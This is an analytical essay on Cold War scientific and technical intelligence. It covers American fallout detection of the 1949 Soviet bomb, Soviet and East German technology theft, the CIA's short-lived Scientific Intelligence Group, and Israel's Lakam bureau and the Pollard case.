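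The three reviews agree that American agencies should follow foreign science and technology more closely, but they do not provide three separate measurements of under-collection. None of the public versions gives the share of requirements answered or compares hours spent with priorities. The 2005 commission comes closest to showing a real loss, because it examined a specific programme that the agencies had missed and believed it had found information that would have helped them detect the programme.

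### Who should read the open literature

Successive reviews have asked the government to make better use of published science, but they have disagreed about who should do the work. In 1952 the CIA's inspectors thought the surest solution was to move it out of the intelligence agencies altogether. The CIA classified Soviet papers once it had processed them, so American scientists who wanted to read them could not. If the work were public, universities, foundations and companies with Russian-speaking scientists could share it, and refugees with scientific training could help without needing access to secrets.

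The inspectors found that the American Chemical Society's existing abstracts of Soviet chemistry were entirely satisfactory and that those in physics and biology were reasonably good. They expected an open system to be faster and to give analysts the help of many more scientists, but they made no firm recommendation because the scientific office was sponsoring a study of the question.

The 2013 commission wanted to keep the work inside the intelligence agencies. It asked them to create an "appropriately sized" cell for scientific and technical intelligence within a year. The cell would make more use of open sources and recruit people who knew science, engineering and business. The 2005 commission had asked for an intermediate arrangement in which intelligence officers would filter open sources themselves but work much more closely with biologists elsewhere in the government.

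An outside centre would find it easier to hire foreign-born scientists and could share its translations with everyone. An inside cell could compare a published paper with an agent's report, and it would not reveal which papers interested the government. Most of these advantages could be combined if an outside centre translated and indexed the literature for all users, while a small inside cell searched it for answers to secret questions.

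Persuading someone to take responsibility for producing the intelligence may be harder. A senior official at the National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research, complained to the 2005 commission about the poor quality of the biological intelligence the institutes received. When told that the institutes could analyse open sources themselves, the official was immediately reluctant.

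Open literature can reveal a great deal when someone does collect it. Weber recounts that by 1955, American analysts believed leading Soviet scientists were working on a satellite. They based this largely on Soviet technical papers, popular articles and broadcasts about space travel. In April of that year, the Soviet Academy of Sciences announced that it had set up a permanent commission on interplanetary travel.

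### When more collectors would not help

That warning also illustrates an important objection to the specialists' case, which is that more reports on Soviet rocketry might have made no difference. The CIA's scientific office had the information two years before Sputnik and understood what it meant. It argued that the first country into space would gain an enormous psychological advantage, but Weber writes that few people at the top of the government grasped how the world would react, and that no amount of forewarning changed this. In earlier discussions about satellites, officials had usually dismissed the idea as fit for the science-fiction comic strip hero Buck Rogers.

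Iraq before the 2003 invasion is the best-known failure of analysis. In October 2002 American agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme. After the invasion, investigators found no direct evidence of plans for a new programme after 1996. The commission wrote in its covering letter, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*, that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about Iraq's suspected weapons. Analysts had underestimated Iraq in 1991 and had reason to fear doing so again. More collectors might have found a well-placed Iraqi who said that the programme was over, but analysts who expected deception might not have believed him.

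Technical findings can also lose their meaning when analysts explain them to policymakers. Brian Holmes and Max Greenlee argue in War on the Rocks' *More Art than Science* that intelligence agencies tried to fit a highly technical assessment into a few sentences in the 2002 estimate on Iraq. They want intelligence officers to learn how to explain science to people without scientific training. This would help a president understand what the agencies know and how sure they are, but it would not give the agencies information they lack.

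Collection and analysis are hard to separate. The agencies fell back on assumptions about Iraq partly because they had little reliable information from inside the country. Sometimes agencies had the raw material but did not analyse it. In 1952 the inspectors reported that the Air Force had rejected a programme of analysis proposed by the CIA's scientific office. An independent study from Brookhaven, an American nuclear research laboratory, later supported the office, and the inspectors believed that the analysis would have revealed a good deal about the Soviet atomic programme. They suggested no remedy beyond learning from the failure.

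Secrecy inside a government can do as much damage as secrecy abroad, and specialist units can make internal secrecy worse. In the early 1950s the head of the CIA's nuclear analysis division personally approved every clearance for some of the most sensitive atomic information. According to Weber, the division head used this power to cut his division off from the rest of the CIA, and at times he worked outside his superiors' control and dealt directly with the director. Information began to flow more normally only after he left for the U-2 project in August 1955 and Scoville took over the scientific office.

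## What specialist programmes have delivered

The results of specialist programmes are better evidence of their value than gaps in other agencies' files, and three programmes left unusually full records. The US Air Force used filters on aircraft to catch debris from atomic tests. The Soviet Union gave its spies lists of the Western technology its weapons designers wanted, and East Germany's foreign intelligence service supplied the country's industry with Western secrets. The Air Force wanted to detect a danger, while the two communist governments mostly wanted designs to copy. None of the three programmes had a comparison group of general collectors pursuing the same questions, although the Soviet case comes close.

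### Air sampling and the Soviet test of 1949

In September 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, who ran the CIA's short-lived predecessor, asked General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, about instruments that could detect a foreign atomic explosion. Groves replied in December that detection was feasible but that the instruments and procedures needed work. Little had come of this by April 1947, when Lewis Strauss, a former banker, joined the new Atomic Energy Commission. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) reports that Strauss asked within a week whether anyone had taken measures to detect a Soviet test and was told that no one had.

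In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. Northrup and Rock, who give the fullest account of the programme and write as its admirers, explain that his order covered collecting the data, analysing them and reporting the result. This made one organisation responsible for the whole process, but the order provided no money and set no priority.

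#### How the filters worked

An atomic bomb exploded in the open air vaporises, and the vapour cools into fine radioactive particles that the wind can carry for thousands of miles. During American tests in the Pacific in spring 1948, the Air Force showed that filter paper mounted on the outside of an aircraft could catch these particles. Weather observations from the same tests suggested where over the Pacific to intercept air moving east from the Soviet Union.

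The Air Force then fitted filters to B-29s that were already flying long weather patrols, including one between Japan and Alaska. The crews did not know about the secret mission, only that every three hours they had to depressurise the aircraft and put in a new piece of paper. Technicians on the ground measured each paper's radioactivity in counts per minute, and a high reading set off an alert. Other agencies listened for the sound of an explosion, watched for earth tremors and collected rainwater. A Navy station on Kodiak Island, Alaska, had an aluminium roof that drained into a tank, so staff could collect fallout from rain or, in dry weather, by hosing down the roof.

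The programme had a specialised question, equipment and analysts, but it borrowed its aircraft and crews from the weather service. That made it much cheaper than it would have been with its own fleet, but its managers still had trouble getting money. They asked for $30 million for research and development in the 1949 financial year. A committee chaired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer would approve only debris sampling and some seismic studies, and the request shrank to $12 million and then $6 million.

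#### Alert 112

On 3 September 1949 a filter flown for three hours at 18,000 feet between Japan and Alaska gave a reading of 85 counts per minute, which set off the system's 112th alert. The earlier alerts had come from volcanoes, earthquakes or ordinary variation in background radioactivity. The Air Force, drawing on experience, had recently lowered the threshold for aircraft filters from 100 counts to 50, so a reading of 85 would not have raised an alert in July. But a second filter paper from the same aircraft gave 153, which would have passed the old threshold too.

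Over the Labor Day weekend, staff in Washington plotted how fast the radioactivity decayed, and the material looked increasingly like fresh debris from a nuclear explosion. Between 3 and 16 September the Air Force flew 92 special missions, from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. They collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts per minute. Foreign Policy recounts that by 9 September the CIA's director could tell President Truman about "abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific, but not yet its cause.

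The samples went to Tracerlab, a company under contract to the Air Force, and to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, where chemists separated the isotopes in the debris. Each radioactive isotope decays at its own fixed rate, so the proportions in a sample reveal its age. Suppose that an explosion produces equal amounts of two isotopes, one with a half-life of 3 days and the other with a half-life of 13. After *t* days, the ratio of the first to the second is

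R = 2^(−t/3) ÷ 2^(−t/13)

and solving for *t* gives

t = log₂(1/R) ÷ (1/3 − 1/13).

If a chemist finds one-fifth as much of the first isotope as of the second, R is 0.2 and the explosion happened about nine days earlier. Real bombs produce unequal amounts of the two, so chemists also need to know the starting proportions. Tracerlab calibrated its work with material irradiated at Los Alamos. Dates from several isotope pairs should agree if all the debris came from one explosion, whereas debris from a reactor that had run for months would contain material of many ages.

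Chemical analysis of the debris dated the explosion to between 26 and 29 August. Meteorologists traced the winds backwards and placed it somewhere over Asia, within a band covering most of the Soviet Union. Vannevar Bush, who had criticised the CIA in 1948, chaired a panel that reviewed the evidence. It concluded that the debris was consistent with an atomic bomb similar in composition to the first American one. Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. According to History News Network, the Soviet leaders had not known that the United States could identify signs of an atomic test.

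The other instruments had missed the test. A detailed search of the acoustic records found weak signals at two stations, but only after the chemists had supplied a date. These signals placed the explosion at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, and put its size at about 20 kilotons.

Meanwhile, the board that controlled military research budgets nearly shut down much of the work. A review panel it had set up in the spring recommended a budget $1.7 million below what the programme had already committed, and by 16 September the board had ordered a stop to further spending. The detection office persuaded the board's chairman to reverse the order because of the work the office was doing that week.

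#### What the filters could not do

The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet test had been wrong by years. In December 1947 the agency thought a Soviet bomb doubtful before 1953 and almost impossible before 1951. In July 1948 it moved the earliest possible date to mid-1950 and named mid-1953 as the most likely. By the summer of 1949 it had changed the earliest date to mid-1951, making the forecast less accurate as the test approached. On the weekend of the alert, a chart in the detection office still gave 1953 as the most likely date.

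The filters could not correct these forecasts, because there was no debris to catch until a bomb had exploded. A forecast needed information about Soviet uranium supplies, reactors and plutonium production. The detection office later looked for signs of such production, according to the National Security Archive. Within a few weeks of the 1949 test, it reported that the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb, and its analysis of the debris revealed something about the bomb's design, but it could not tell how many more bombs there were.

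The programme's advantage over general collection was that it started early. Eisenhower assigned the task when official forecasts suggested there would be nothing to detect for years, and a dedicated office continued the filter flights when its funders doubted their value. An organisation that divided its effort according to the forecasts could reasonably have waited. Nobody can say how soon the United States would otherwise have learned of the test, but the Soviet Union did not announce it.

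### The Soviet request system

The Soviet system was much larger, and its customers ran it. The Military-Industrial Commission coordinated the development of all Soviet weapons, and its members included the ministers responsible for aircraft, missiles, electronics and nuclear weapons. Design bureaus in 12 industries told it which Western documents and equipment they wanted. The commission ranked their requests by how badly a weapon project needed the item and how many projects could use it, as the CIA's *Soviet Requirements for Western Technology* explains. It then assigned each approved request to one or more collectors. The collectors included the KGB, the GRU and at least four civilian organisations, such as the Ministry of Foreign Trade. Eastern European intelligence services also did some of the collecting.

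These requests were much more specific than the long general guides that the CIA's scientific analysts sent out in the 1950s. In the late 1970s three ministries jointly asked for the components of a digital memory for cruise missiles. The request had the highest priority code and a spending limit of 170,000 roubles, and the KGB was assigned to collect the components. Some requests named the Western company that made an item, and even a person who had it.

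Western governments learned how the system worked largely from Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer and KGB colonel who assessed the material that the KGB's scientific spies collected. He volunteered to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell, and he supplied about 4,000 documents. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981. According to Weiss's *The Farewell Dossier*, a few American officials had suspected a Soviet master plan since the early 1970s. When they asked for help investigating it, the people in charge of intelligence requirements told them that there was "no evidence", no requirement and no source.

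#### What the numbers show

The US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) has the fullest public figures. It draws on Soviet data and covers all the collectors together.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Requests issued each year in the early 1980s | More than 3,500 |
| Share met each year, fully or partly | About one-third |
| Requests fully met in 1976–80 | More than 3,500 |
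| Share of these that Soviet officials rated most significant | 5–10% |
| Pieces of equipment obtained each year | 6,000–10,000, about half of them used in military research |
| Documents obtained each year | About 100,000, about 20% of them used in military research |
| Research costs that Soviet officials said they saved in 1976–80 | 1.4 billion roubles |

Weiss gives a much higher success rate, with the KGB's scientific officers meeting between two-thirds and three-quarters of their requirements. He may have counted only the KGB's share of the work, or used a longer period. Unmet requests stayed on the list, so both figures could be right. If collectors meet one-third of the outstanding requests each year, eight twenty-sevenths of the original requests are left after three years, which means they have met about 70%.

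In the most striking success, collectors obtained documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter. Soviet officials estimated that the documents saved five years of development and 35 million roubles, and Soviet engineers used them as the technical basis for a new fighter radar. The commission's lists also named at least 35 scientific conferences as potential sources, and Soviet officials credited about seven of them with saving about 100 person-years of research. About 90% of the documents the system collected were unclassified.

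Spies still mattered more than that percentage suggests. The Soviet and Eastern European intelligence services helped meet 60–70% of the requests that collectors fully met, but about 90% of those that Soviet officials rated most significant. Academic and other overt collectors met about a fifth of the total and only about 5% of the most significant.

#### Reasons to inflate the savings

The ministries that had asked for the material estimated the savings. The commission combined their estimates in an annual report for the Communist Party's Central Committee and the head of the government, with copies for the collectors. Almost everyone involved had a reason to report success. The ministries had to justify their requests, the collectors wanted credit for meeting them, and the commission was reporting on a programme it ran. A ministry might occasionally have preferred to report a low figure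 to protect its research budget, but the incentives mostly favoured high ones.

The US Department of Defense acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings, but considered these figures conservative. The figures mainly covered salaries and other running costs, left out capital costs, and counted each saving only in the year of acquisition. These are good reasons to think the totals were incomplete, but they do not show that a ministry was honest when it claimed that a document had saved two years of work.

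The Reagan administration had its own reasons to publish large numbers, since it wanted tighter export controls and better security at defence companies. It sent the paper to thousands of people in industry and foreign governments. Gates (1985), then the CIA's head of analysis, hinted in a covering letter, *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, that the agency had prepared the paper.

The savings also look less impressive beside the cost. In the late 1970s the commission reserved about half a billion roubles a year to buy Western equipment and documents, or roughly 2.5 billion over five years. The claimed savings of 1.4 billion would not have covered that if the commission had spent it all, but the department gives no figure for actual spending. The Soviet Union also got better weapons, a benefit the savings figure does not include. But the department found that the time needed to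 bring an advanced weapon into service had stayed about the same, so the years that engineers saved in research did not produce new weapons sooner.

In 1979, Soviet collectors obtained 156 samples of equipment and 3,896 documents for the aircraft industry, according to a leaked Soviet report described in the Washington Post's *Soviets Angry at French Leak* (1985). Engineers used 87 of the samples (56%) but only 346 of the documents (9%). The report claimed savings of 48.6 million roubles. The Soviet embassy in Paris called the leaked documents fraudulent.

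#### Two services, one list

Comparing the KGB with the GRU is the nearest thing to a test of specialist collection, because they organised their scientific work differently. The KGB set up a scientific branch, Directorate T, in 1970. By the mid-1980s it had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad, and most of those abroad were scientific specialists. The GRU had no headquarters unit for scientific collection and no separate corps of scientific officers. Its regional directorates did the work, and all of its roughly 1,500 officers abroad had to collect scientific information alongside their other duties.

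The US Department of Defense judged that the GRU probably met two to ten times as many requests as the KGB for five important ministries. The GRU had about five times as many officers abroad as Directorate T, so the last column of the table divides the department's ratios by five.

| Ministry's main products | Requests met by the GRU for each one met by the KGB | The same, adjusted for officers abroad |
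|---|---|---|
| Communications equipment | 10 | 2 |
| Ammunition and explosives | 5 | 1 |
| Missiles and spacecraft | 5 | 1 |
| Nuclear weapons and lasers | 2 | 0.4 |
| Radars and large computers | 2 | 0.4 |

Per officer, neither service was clearly better. This per-officer comparison is rough and probably unfair to the GRU, whose officers spent part of their time on other subjects. It also covers only five of the twelve ministries, and the department did not say how the services compared on the other seven.

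The GRU's success counts against the view that scientific collection needs its own branch. The department attributed this success to the GRU's scientific outlook, bolder methods, wider choice of cover jobs and clearer understanding of what the customers wanted. But the GRU was not a general service like the CIA's area divisions. Most of its officers had technical training, and they worked from the same detailed request lists as the KGB. The comparison suggests that a service can do without a separate scientific branch if its ordinary officers have technical training and firm tasks, but it offers little evidence about a service whose officers have neither.

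### East German informants and productivity

Economists can measure results better for East Germany, because they can compare what its spies sent home with what its industries then achieved. Its foreign intelligence service, part of the Ministry for State Security (Stasi), had a sector for science and technology and logged incoming material in a database called SIRA. According to the Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, the database lists 189,725 pieces of information received between 1970 and 1989, or about 26 a day, with the date of each and the code name of its source.

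Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used these records to estimate the economic value of the spying. They matched the information to sectors of the economy and compared the flow to each sector with its gap in total factor productivity between West and East Germany. Total factor productivity measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital, so it rises when a factory adopts a better process without adding workers or machines. If espionage helped, the gap should have narrowed more in sectors that received more information.

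East German spying narrowed the country's productivity gap with West Germany. An increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information, a typical difference in how much arrived, narrowed the gap by 7.3 percentage points, according to *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington research group. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

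This effect was large relative to East Germany's low productivity. ITIF's *Industrial Espionage Reduced Productivity Gap* (2020) puts West German productivity by then at about 3.6 times East Germany's, so East Germany was at about 28% of the West German level. Taking off the 13.3% attributed to espionage leaves about 24%. Two decades of successful espionage therefore narrowed the gap by roughly four percentage points, leaving more than 70.

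ITIF also reports figures from the study's 2017 working paper, which put the overall effect of espionage at 10.3% and the productivity gain in electronics at 41%. It also estimated a return of more than 500 to 1, with an €11 million programme creating €5.8 billion in value. The return is the least reliable of these figures because it depends heavily on which costs the calculation includes. A service with informants throughout West Germany, and headquarters staff to run them, must have cost much more than €11 million over two decades.

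The gains came mainly from relatively few high-quality pieces of information. Soviet officials likewise rated only 5–10% of the requests they had fully met as most significant. A programme that rewards its officers for the number of reports they send may therefore produce many reports of little value. The gains were largest in sectors that were already close to the West German level, probably because their engineers could understand and use what the spies had taken.

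Comparing sectors is difficult because governments do not hand out secrets at random. If the Stasi concentrated on industries that the East German government was already favouring with money and skilled workers, some of the improvement would have come from the money and the workers. If it concentrated on industries in trouble, the comparison would understate how useful espionage was. The study also compares more spying with less, rather than a scientific sector with general intelligence officers who might have sent home some of the same material.

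The historian Kristie Macrakis, who studied the Stasi's technical espionage, argues that spying could not replace research. A country that copies is always working on what its rival has already finished. Stolen plans also leave out much of what engineers learn by designing something themselves. The secrecy that protects a source also keeps the plans from many people who could use them.

Her argument is compatible with the economists' results, because espionage could raise East German productivity and still leave the country far behind, as seems to have happened. The Soviet record also supports her. Most Soviet microchips descended from Western originals, and in one case engineers copied even the number of an Intel processor. The US Department of Defense expected copying to fail as chips grew more complex, because it would mean tracing hundreds of thousands of connections and then mastering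 the production process. Weiss cites Roald Sagdeev, a science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, who wrote that the Soviet Union was 15 years behind the West in computers and microelectronics.

### Copying a design and assessing a danger

A government that steals technology usually knows what it wants. The Soviet engineers who asked for an American machine for testing memory chips knew which company made it, and once they had it, they could take it apart and find out whether their copy worked. But a government trying to assess a danger may not know that the laboratory or weapon exists, and it has no simple way to test whether it has understood a report correctly.

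Copying a technology also takes far more information than warning of one. To build a radar, an engineer needs the circuit designs, materials and production methods, and a missing detail can stop the work. The American filters in 1949 established one fact well enough for a presidential announcement, without revealing the bomb's design. The roubles and productivity points in the Soviet and East German records therefore do not show how well such a programme would warn of a danger. The value of a warning depends on what leaders do with it, so a ministry cannot list it as money saved in an annual report.

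Some of the technology the Soviet Union stole did help it assess a danger. Its engineers used the F-18 documents and papers on the F-14 to specify equipment that could jam both aircraft's radars. Tolkachev's reports on Soviet radar were useful to the American Air Force for much the same reason. In such cases, the technical details that help designers copy a weapon also help planners defend against it.

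The organisation of the Soviet system is also relevant to warning. The Military-Industrial Commission ran the kind of programme that Scoville had wanted at the CIA, in which each request had a named collector and a customer who reported on whether the material was useful. The commission's members had the advantage of controlling both the money and the weapons projects. Warning analysts seldom have such power over their collectors.

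Detailed lists also carry a risk that vaguer ones do not, because anyone who steals one learns what its owner lacks. Vetrov gave the French the names of more than 200 of the KGB's scientific officers abroad and a record of what they had not yet obtained. Weiss, a National Security Council staff member, proposed using that record to supply the KGB with faulty versions of what it wanted. By his account, which credits his own idea with great success, the CIA and its partners passed on defective computer chips, turbines and factory plans. Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and sources, and the KGB's scientific operations in Europe collapsed, though some GRU officers escaped exposure. A government that lists its questions about a danger takes a similar risk, since a stolen list would reveal what it does not know.

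## Whether a specialist unit can last: the CIA's trial and Israel's separate bureau

The KGB's scientific branch and its East German counterpart both lasted until the governments they served collapsed. The CIA's Scientific Intelligence Group had authority to run operations for three and a half years, from September 1962 to March 1966. It was a specialist unit inside a general service, and the divisions around it kept all their powers. Most of what the public knows about this trial comes from the CIA history. Because the group's former chief wrote it, its admissions of failure carry more weight than its complaints about the divisions.

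### Six hundred applicants

When Helms approved the plan, he and the leaders of the Foreign Intelligence Staff agreed that the group should hire and train people before it used its new powers. They also put off issuing the formal instruction to the rest of the Clandestine Service about those powers. The group was to cover the physical, life, earth and space sciences. It started with a nuclear physicist, a medical doctor and very few others.

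The most suitable recruits already worked for the CIA, usually in good posts under division chiefs who wanted to keep them. Helms told a senior official to negotiate for certain officers. The group had planned to win over each officer first, but the official went straight to the Soviet Russia Division. Its chief responded with his protest of January 1963 against a second operating unit. Karamessines wrote on the protest that he was sure they could reconcile the division's views "with our needs". The division lent the group one officer, who went back after about six months.

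The group then advertised in newspapers and professional magazines in several cities, without naming the employer. Over about eighteen months it reviewed some 600 applicant files, including some from the Office of Scientific Intelligence, which was looking for the same kind of people. It hired one officer this way in 1963 and very few in the next two years. Helms had asked for special posts with higher pay for scientists, but the group got only one and never used it. By the end of 1963 the group was still far below its authorised strength, even though cuts across the CIA had lowered that figure.

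New people arrived in 1964, but most had never worked on a scientific case, and the few experienced officers had to supervise them while trying to develop operations. Others left. One officer resigned after less than a year to work at North American Aviation, and a promising trainee returned to university to study earth science. The head of the life sciences section moved to the CIA's new science directorate, which offered more responsibility. After the head's assistant also left, the section was empty for more than a year.

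These losses came before the group's serious quarrel with the Soviet Russia Division, so the quarrel cannot explain them. Even without any conflict, the group would have had trouble keeping staff, because it needed people who were good at both science and secret work, and such people could easily find other jobs.

### Work with a willing division

In 1963 and most of 1964, the group spent about a third of its working time, excluding hiring and training, on staff chores for senior managers. It spent the rest on research, planning and operations. Perhaps two-thirds of the operational work was with or for the Western Europe Division, which asked for advice, accepted most of the group's proposals and agreed that the group could run a few scientific agents in Europe from headquarters.

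The physicist the group sent abroad in 1963 was the best-known result. Karamessines said that the CIA had many officers who could handle agents but few sources like this one. But by 1965 the group no longer had the people to try the idea again, and in 1967 the physicist left for industry. The mechanical engineer the division transferred to the group was less successful. His case needed an overhaul, but the officer who knew it best was already overworked, and the division recalled the engineer in July 1967.

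The group's other cases were mixed:

- One officer collected physical samples near a gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, in answer to a specific requirement from headquarters.
- In January 1964 an officer joined two specialists on an inspection of a foreign nuclear reactor and other atomic installations, and wrote a secret report for selected readers. A second inspection followed about a year later.
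- A zoologist who had worked for the CIA before found and recruited several scientists in biology and ecology over two or three years.
- A contract agent was supposed to collect survey data for mapping near the Soviet and Chinese frontiers. He produced a modest amount from North Africa and Central America, and the group ended the project in June 1965.
- The group spent months cultivating a foreign space scientist who was doing research in California. He agreed to cooperate, but he was more interested in political work against communism than in collecting scientific secrets.

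By the autumn of 1964 the group also had a network of American scientists and engineers who might introduce it to foreign colleagues. The author concedes that any valuable results the group achieved mostly concerned non-Soviet people and targets. The admission is damaging because Helms had approved the group mainly to learn about Soviet weapons research. The non-Soviet work also shows that a central unit could be useful when the regional division wanted its help.

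### Two offices with a claim on the same people

The group's charter was to guide and coordinate every agent operation against a scientific target. The most important of these targets were Soviet, so the charter overlapped with the Soviet Russia Division's authority over Soviet citizens. The group's planners had deliberately relied on goodwill to resolve this overlap.

Goodwill kept the group and Murphy's division cooperating for a while. When Murphy announced the division's own scientific unit in February 1964, he predicted that its work would "parallel and complement" the group's. The group would mainly look for Western scientists and institutions with access to Soviet scientists, while the division would study the Soviet scientists themselves and take charge of any attempt to recruit one. The unit's first head was easygoing and cooperated with the group, although neither side expected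 every officer in the division to do the same.

The group then drafted its own notice and tried it out on the Western Europe Division, its best partner. The division objected. It had accepted the group's operations one at a time, but it did not want a published statement that the group had a right to run them. The group dropped the notice, so more than a year after Helms had approved the charter, no division had received a copy of it. Three divisions objected to a later proposal to mark scientific cables so that the group would see them, and the group dropped that too.

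Early in 1964, with the approval of Helms's office, Murphy issued two instructions that set out his division's authority over Soviet operations. Neither gave a scientific staff any special role. When the dispute came, he could cite these published rules, while the group had only an internal study.

#### How the clash began

The clash began in November 1964, when the deputy chief of the Foreign Intelligence Staff interviewed a secretary who was resigning because of poor health. He had designed the 1962 plan and was impatient with its slow progress. She had joined the group in July and had spent most of her time rearranging and clearing out files. She told him that the group seemed inactive and needed "firing up". He admitted that she was in no position to judge its operations, but he feared that the divisions would take over the whole field before the group had begun, so he ordered it to choose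 Soviet targets at once.

This led to the approach through a young professor that drew protests from the Soviet Russia and Domestic Operations divisions. The group's officers had picked three Soviet researchers because they were at the professor's university, and in early December the officers began with one of the three. Starting with the people who were easiest to reach lends some support to Murphy's later charge that the group approached Soviet scientists at random. By February 1965 one of the group's officers was writing of "continual harassment". Another observed that the divisions had split up the world so completely that "no person in the world remained unclaimed".

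Karamessines heard about the trouble and asked in January 1965 for a detailed instruction on who was responsible for what. The group finished a first draft in March, and after repeated revisions the staff sent it to the divisions for comment in November. Only the Soviet Russia and Far East divisions objected to giving the group responsibility for operations, but the instruction was never published.

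Murphy moved much faster. In February 1965 he asked the CIA's science directorate to support his division directly, and he worked out with the Domestic Operations Division how the two divisions would collaborate on Soviet scientists. He did not invite the group to either set of talks. After his scientific unit got a new head in April, the division rarely consulted the group about its scientific operations.

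### Murphy and Fitzgerald

Helms, who had approved the group's charter, left the post of Deputy Director for Plans in April 1965 to become the CIA's deputy director, just as the group's staffing was at its best. Desmond Fitzgerald succeeded him. From March to the end of the year, twelve people left the group and only four were replaced. The author blames the divisions' challenges for the collapse in morale, which is plausible because several of the ablest officers left after those challenges began. But the earlier resignations suggest that some would have left anyway.

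In his August memorandum to Fitzgerald, Murphy criticised the group's untrained go-betweens and described the dispute as one between "two separate and mutually exclusive operational philosophies". He wrote that his own division chose its targets carefully and used well-trained people who knew the Soviet Union. He would accept the group's support, but not its direction of any operation against a Soviet target outside his division's control.

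The two approaches were more compatible than Murphy claimed. He had signed the notice calling them complementary only eighteen months earlier, and both units wanted to meet Soviet scientists who travelled. The real disagreement, as Murphy said elsewhere, was over who would choose the targets.

Murphy admitted in a January 1966 memorandum that his own division's approaches to Soviet scientists had produced very little. The division with all the Soviet experience had therefore done no better at recruiting weapons scientists than the group it wanted to restrain. The author found no sign that Fitzgerald ever saw the memorandum.

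Fitzgerald heard both sides at a meeting that month. He decided that a headquarters staff should run as few operations as possible, and mostly ones that helped divisions with little scientific experience. The Soviet Russia Division could manage its own programme, and the CIA could borrow scientists from its science directorate. He was willing to keep a few specialists on the staff for general use.

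His order of 17 March 1966 went to every staff, division and country branch. It gave the group operational responsibilities only when it worked with a division or took on tasks that crossed the divisions' boundaries. It also told the divisions to consult the group on scientific matters before seeking help outside the Clandestine Service. Lloyd George, the head of the Foreign Intelligence Staff, doubted that they would unless Fitzgerald pressed them. The group kept shrinking, and in May 1970 the CIA abolished it and moved its remaining people and duties to a planning group.

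### What the trial tested

The trial was a fair test of whether the CIA could staff a central scientific unit, and the CIA mostly failed. It was also a fair test of whether two offices could share authority over the same Soviet citizens when nobody had settled which had the final say. They could not, at least not after the first friendly officials had moved on.

The CIA's trial was a poor test of whether trained scientists collect better intelligence on weapons. The group began its first concerted operation against Soviet researchers, its main target, in December 1964, and Murphy's campaign began the following February. The group therefore had about two months to show what it could do before its authority became the main issue.

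The group's leaders had expected to need at least two years, and more realistically three, even if every division cooperated fully and some lent their best officers. More than three years passed between the approval and Fitzgerald's order, but the group never had that much cooperation. This helps explain its poor results, but the plan was weak from the start because it depended on the willing help of the Soviet Russia Division, which was bound to lose some control if the group succeeded. Helms could have reduced the risk by publishing the charter in 1962 and saying who would decide when both offices wanted the same scientist. He might also have learned then that the divisions would not accept the plan, which would have saved several years of effort.

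### Israel's separate bureau

Israel avoided this kind of dispute by putting its scientific collectors outside its main intelligence services. The Bureau of Scientific Relations, known by its Hebrew acronym as Lakam or Lekem, belonged to the Defence Ministry and was separate from the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Benjamin Blumberg ran it from 1957 to 1981. It gathered scientific and industrial information, particularly for Israel's nuclear programme. According to FAS's *Lekem*, it used open and secret sources, and its officers served as scientific staff at Israel's embassies.

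Few outsiders seem to have known about Lakam. South African officials did, because they visited it in April 1976 (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Notes on April 1976 South African Visit to Israeli Scientific and Technical Intelligence Organization*, 1976). But a 47-page CIA study of Israel's intelligence services, which Iranians seized at the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, did not mention Lakam (Richelson, *The Jonathan Pollard Spy Case*, 2012).

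Rafi Eitan, a celebrated Mossad veteran, took over Lakam in 1981. In mid-1984 Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy intelligence analyst, offered to spy for Israel. He was a volunteer, like Penkovsky and Tolkachev, and made his offer to Aviem Sella, an Israeli air force colonel studying for a doctorate in New York. Lakam then took over the case.

Lakam ran Pollard much as Scoville would have wanted. His main handler was Joseph Yagur, the science counsellor at Israel's consulate in New York. According to the CIA's 1987 damage assessment, *The Jonathan Jay Pollard Espionage Case*, Yagur gave Pollard a ranked list of subjects: Arab and Pakistani nuclear work, then chemical and biological weapons, then Soviet aircraft, missiles and air defences. Pollard delivered documents every two weeks from January 1985. Once a month he and Yagur met for several hours to discuss new questions and how useful the last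 deliveries had been.

Some requests were precise. Israel had found a way to listen to Soviet military advisers in Damascus, and Yagur asked for an American manual on radio signals to find out whether Israel could decipher what it heard. He also told Pollard that documents on an Argentine-Egyptian missile had filled an important gap. Pollard passed more than 800 documents and about 1,500 daily summaries before the FBI arrested him in November 1985.

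This operation produced a large volume of material, but its value is hard to judge. Much of the detail comes from Pollard, who had a record of exaggeration, although polygraph tests tended to support what he told investigators. The CIA assessment concluded that Pollard had more influence than his handlers on what he took. For example, the Israelis began asking for the daily summaries regularly only after he volunteered them. American intelligence believed that Israel would have won its next war without his documents.

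By then the work had spread well beyond science to subjects such as how Arab armies were deployed. In mid-1985 Yagur asked about the headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization near Tunis, which Israeli aircraft bombed that October. Eitan went further and asked for damaging information about Israeli politicians. Pollard recalled that Yagur, standing behind Eitan, violently shook his head at these requests. Yagur later told Pollard that supplying such material would end the operation. If Pollard's account is right, Yagur, a junior official, was stopping his chief from misusing the unit.

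### A committee that did not supervise

On 1 December 1985 the Israeli government apologised to the United States and promised that if the allegations proved true, the unit would be "completely and permanently dismantled" (*Israel Government Statement on the Pollard Affair*, Jewish Virtual Library, 1985). The government disbanded Lakam in 1986. Pollard received a life sentence in 1987 and left prison on parole in 2015.

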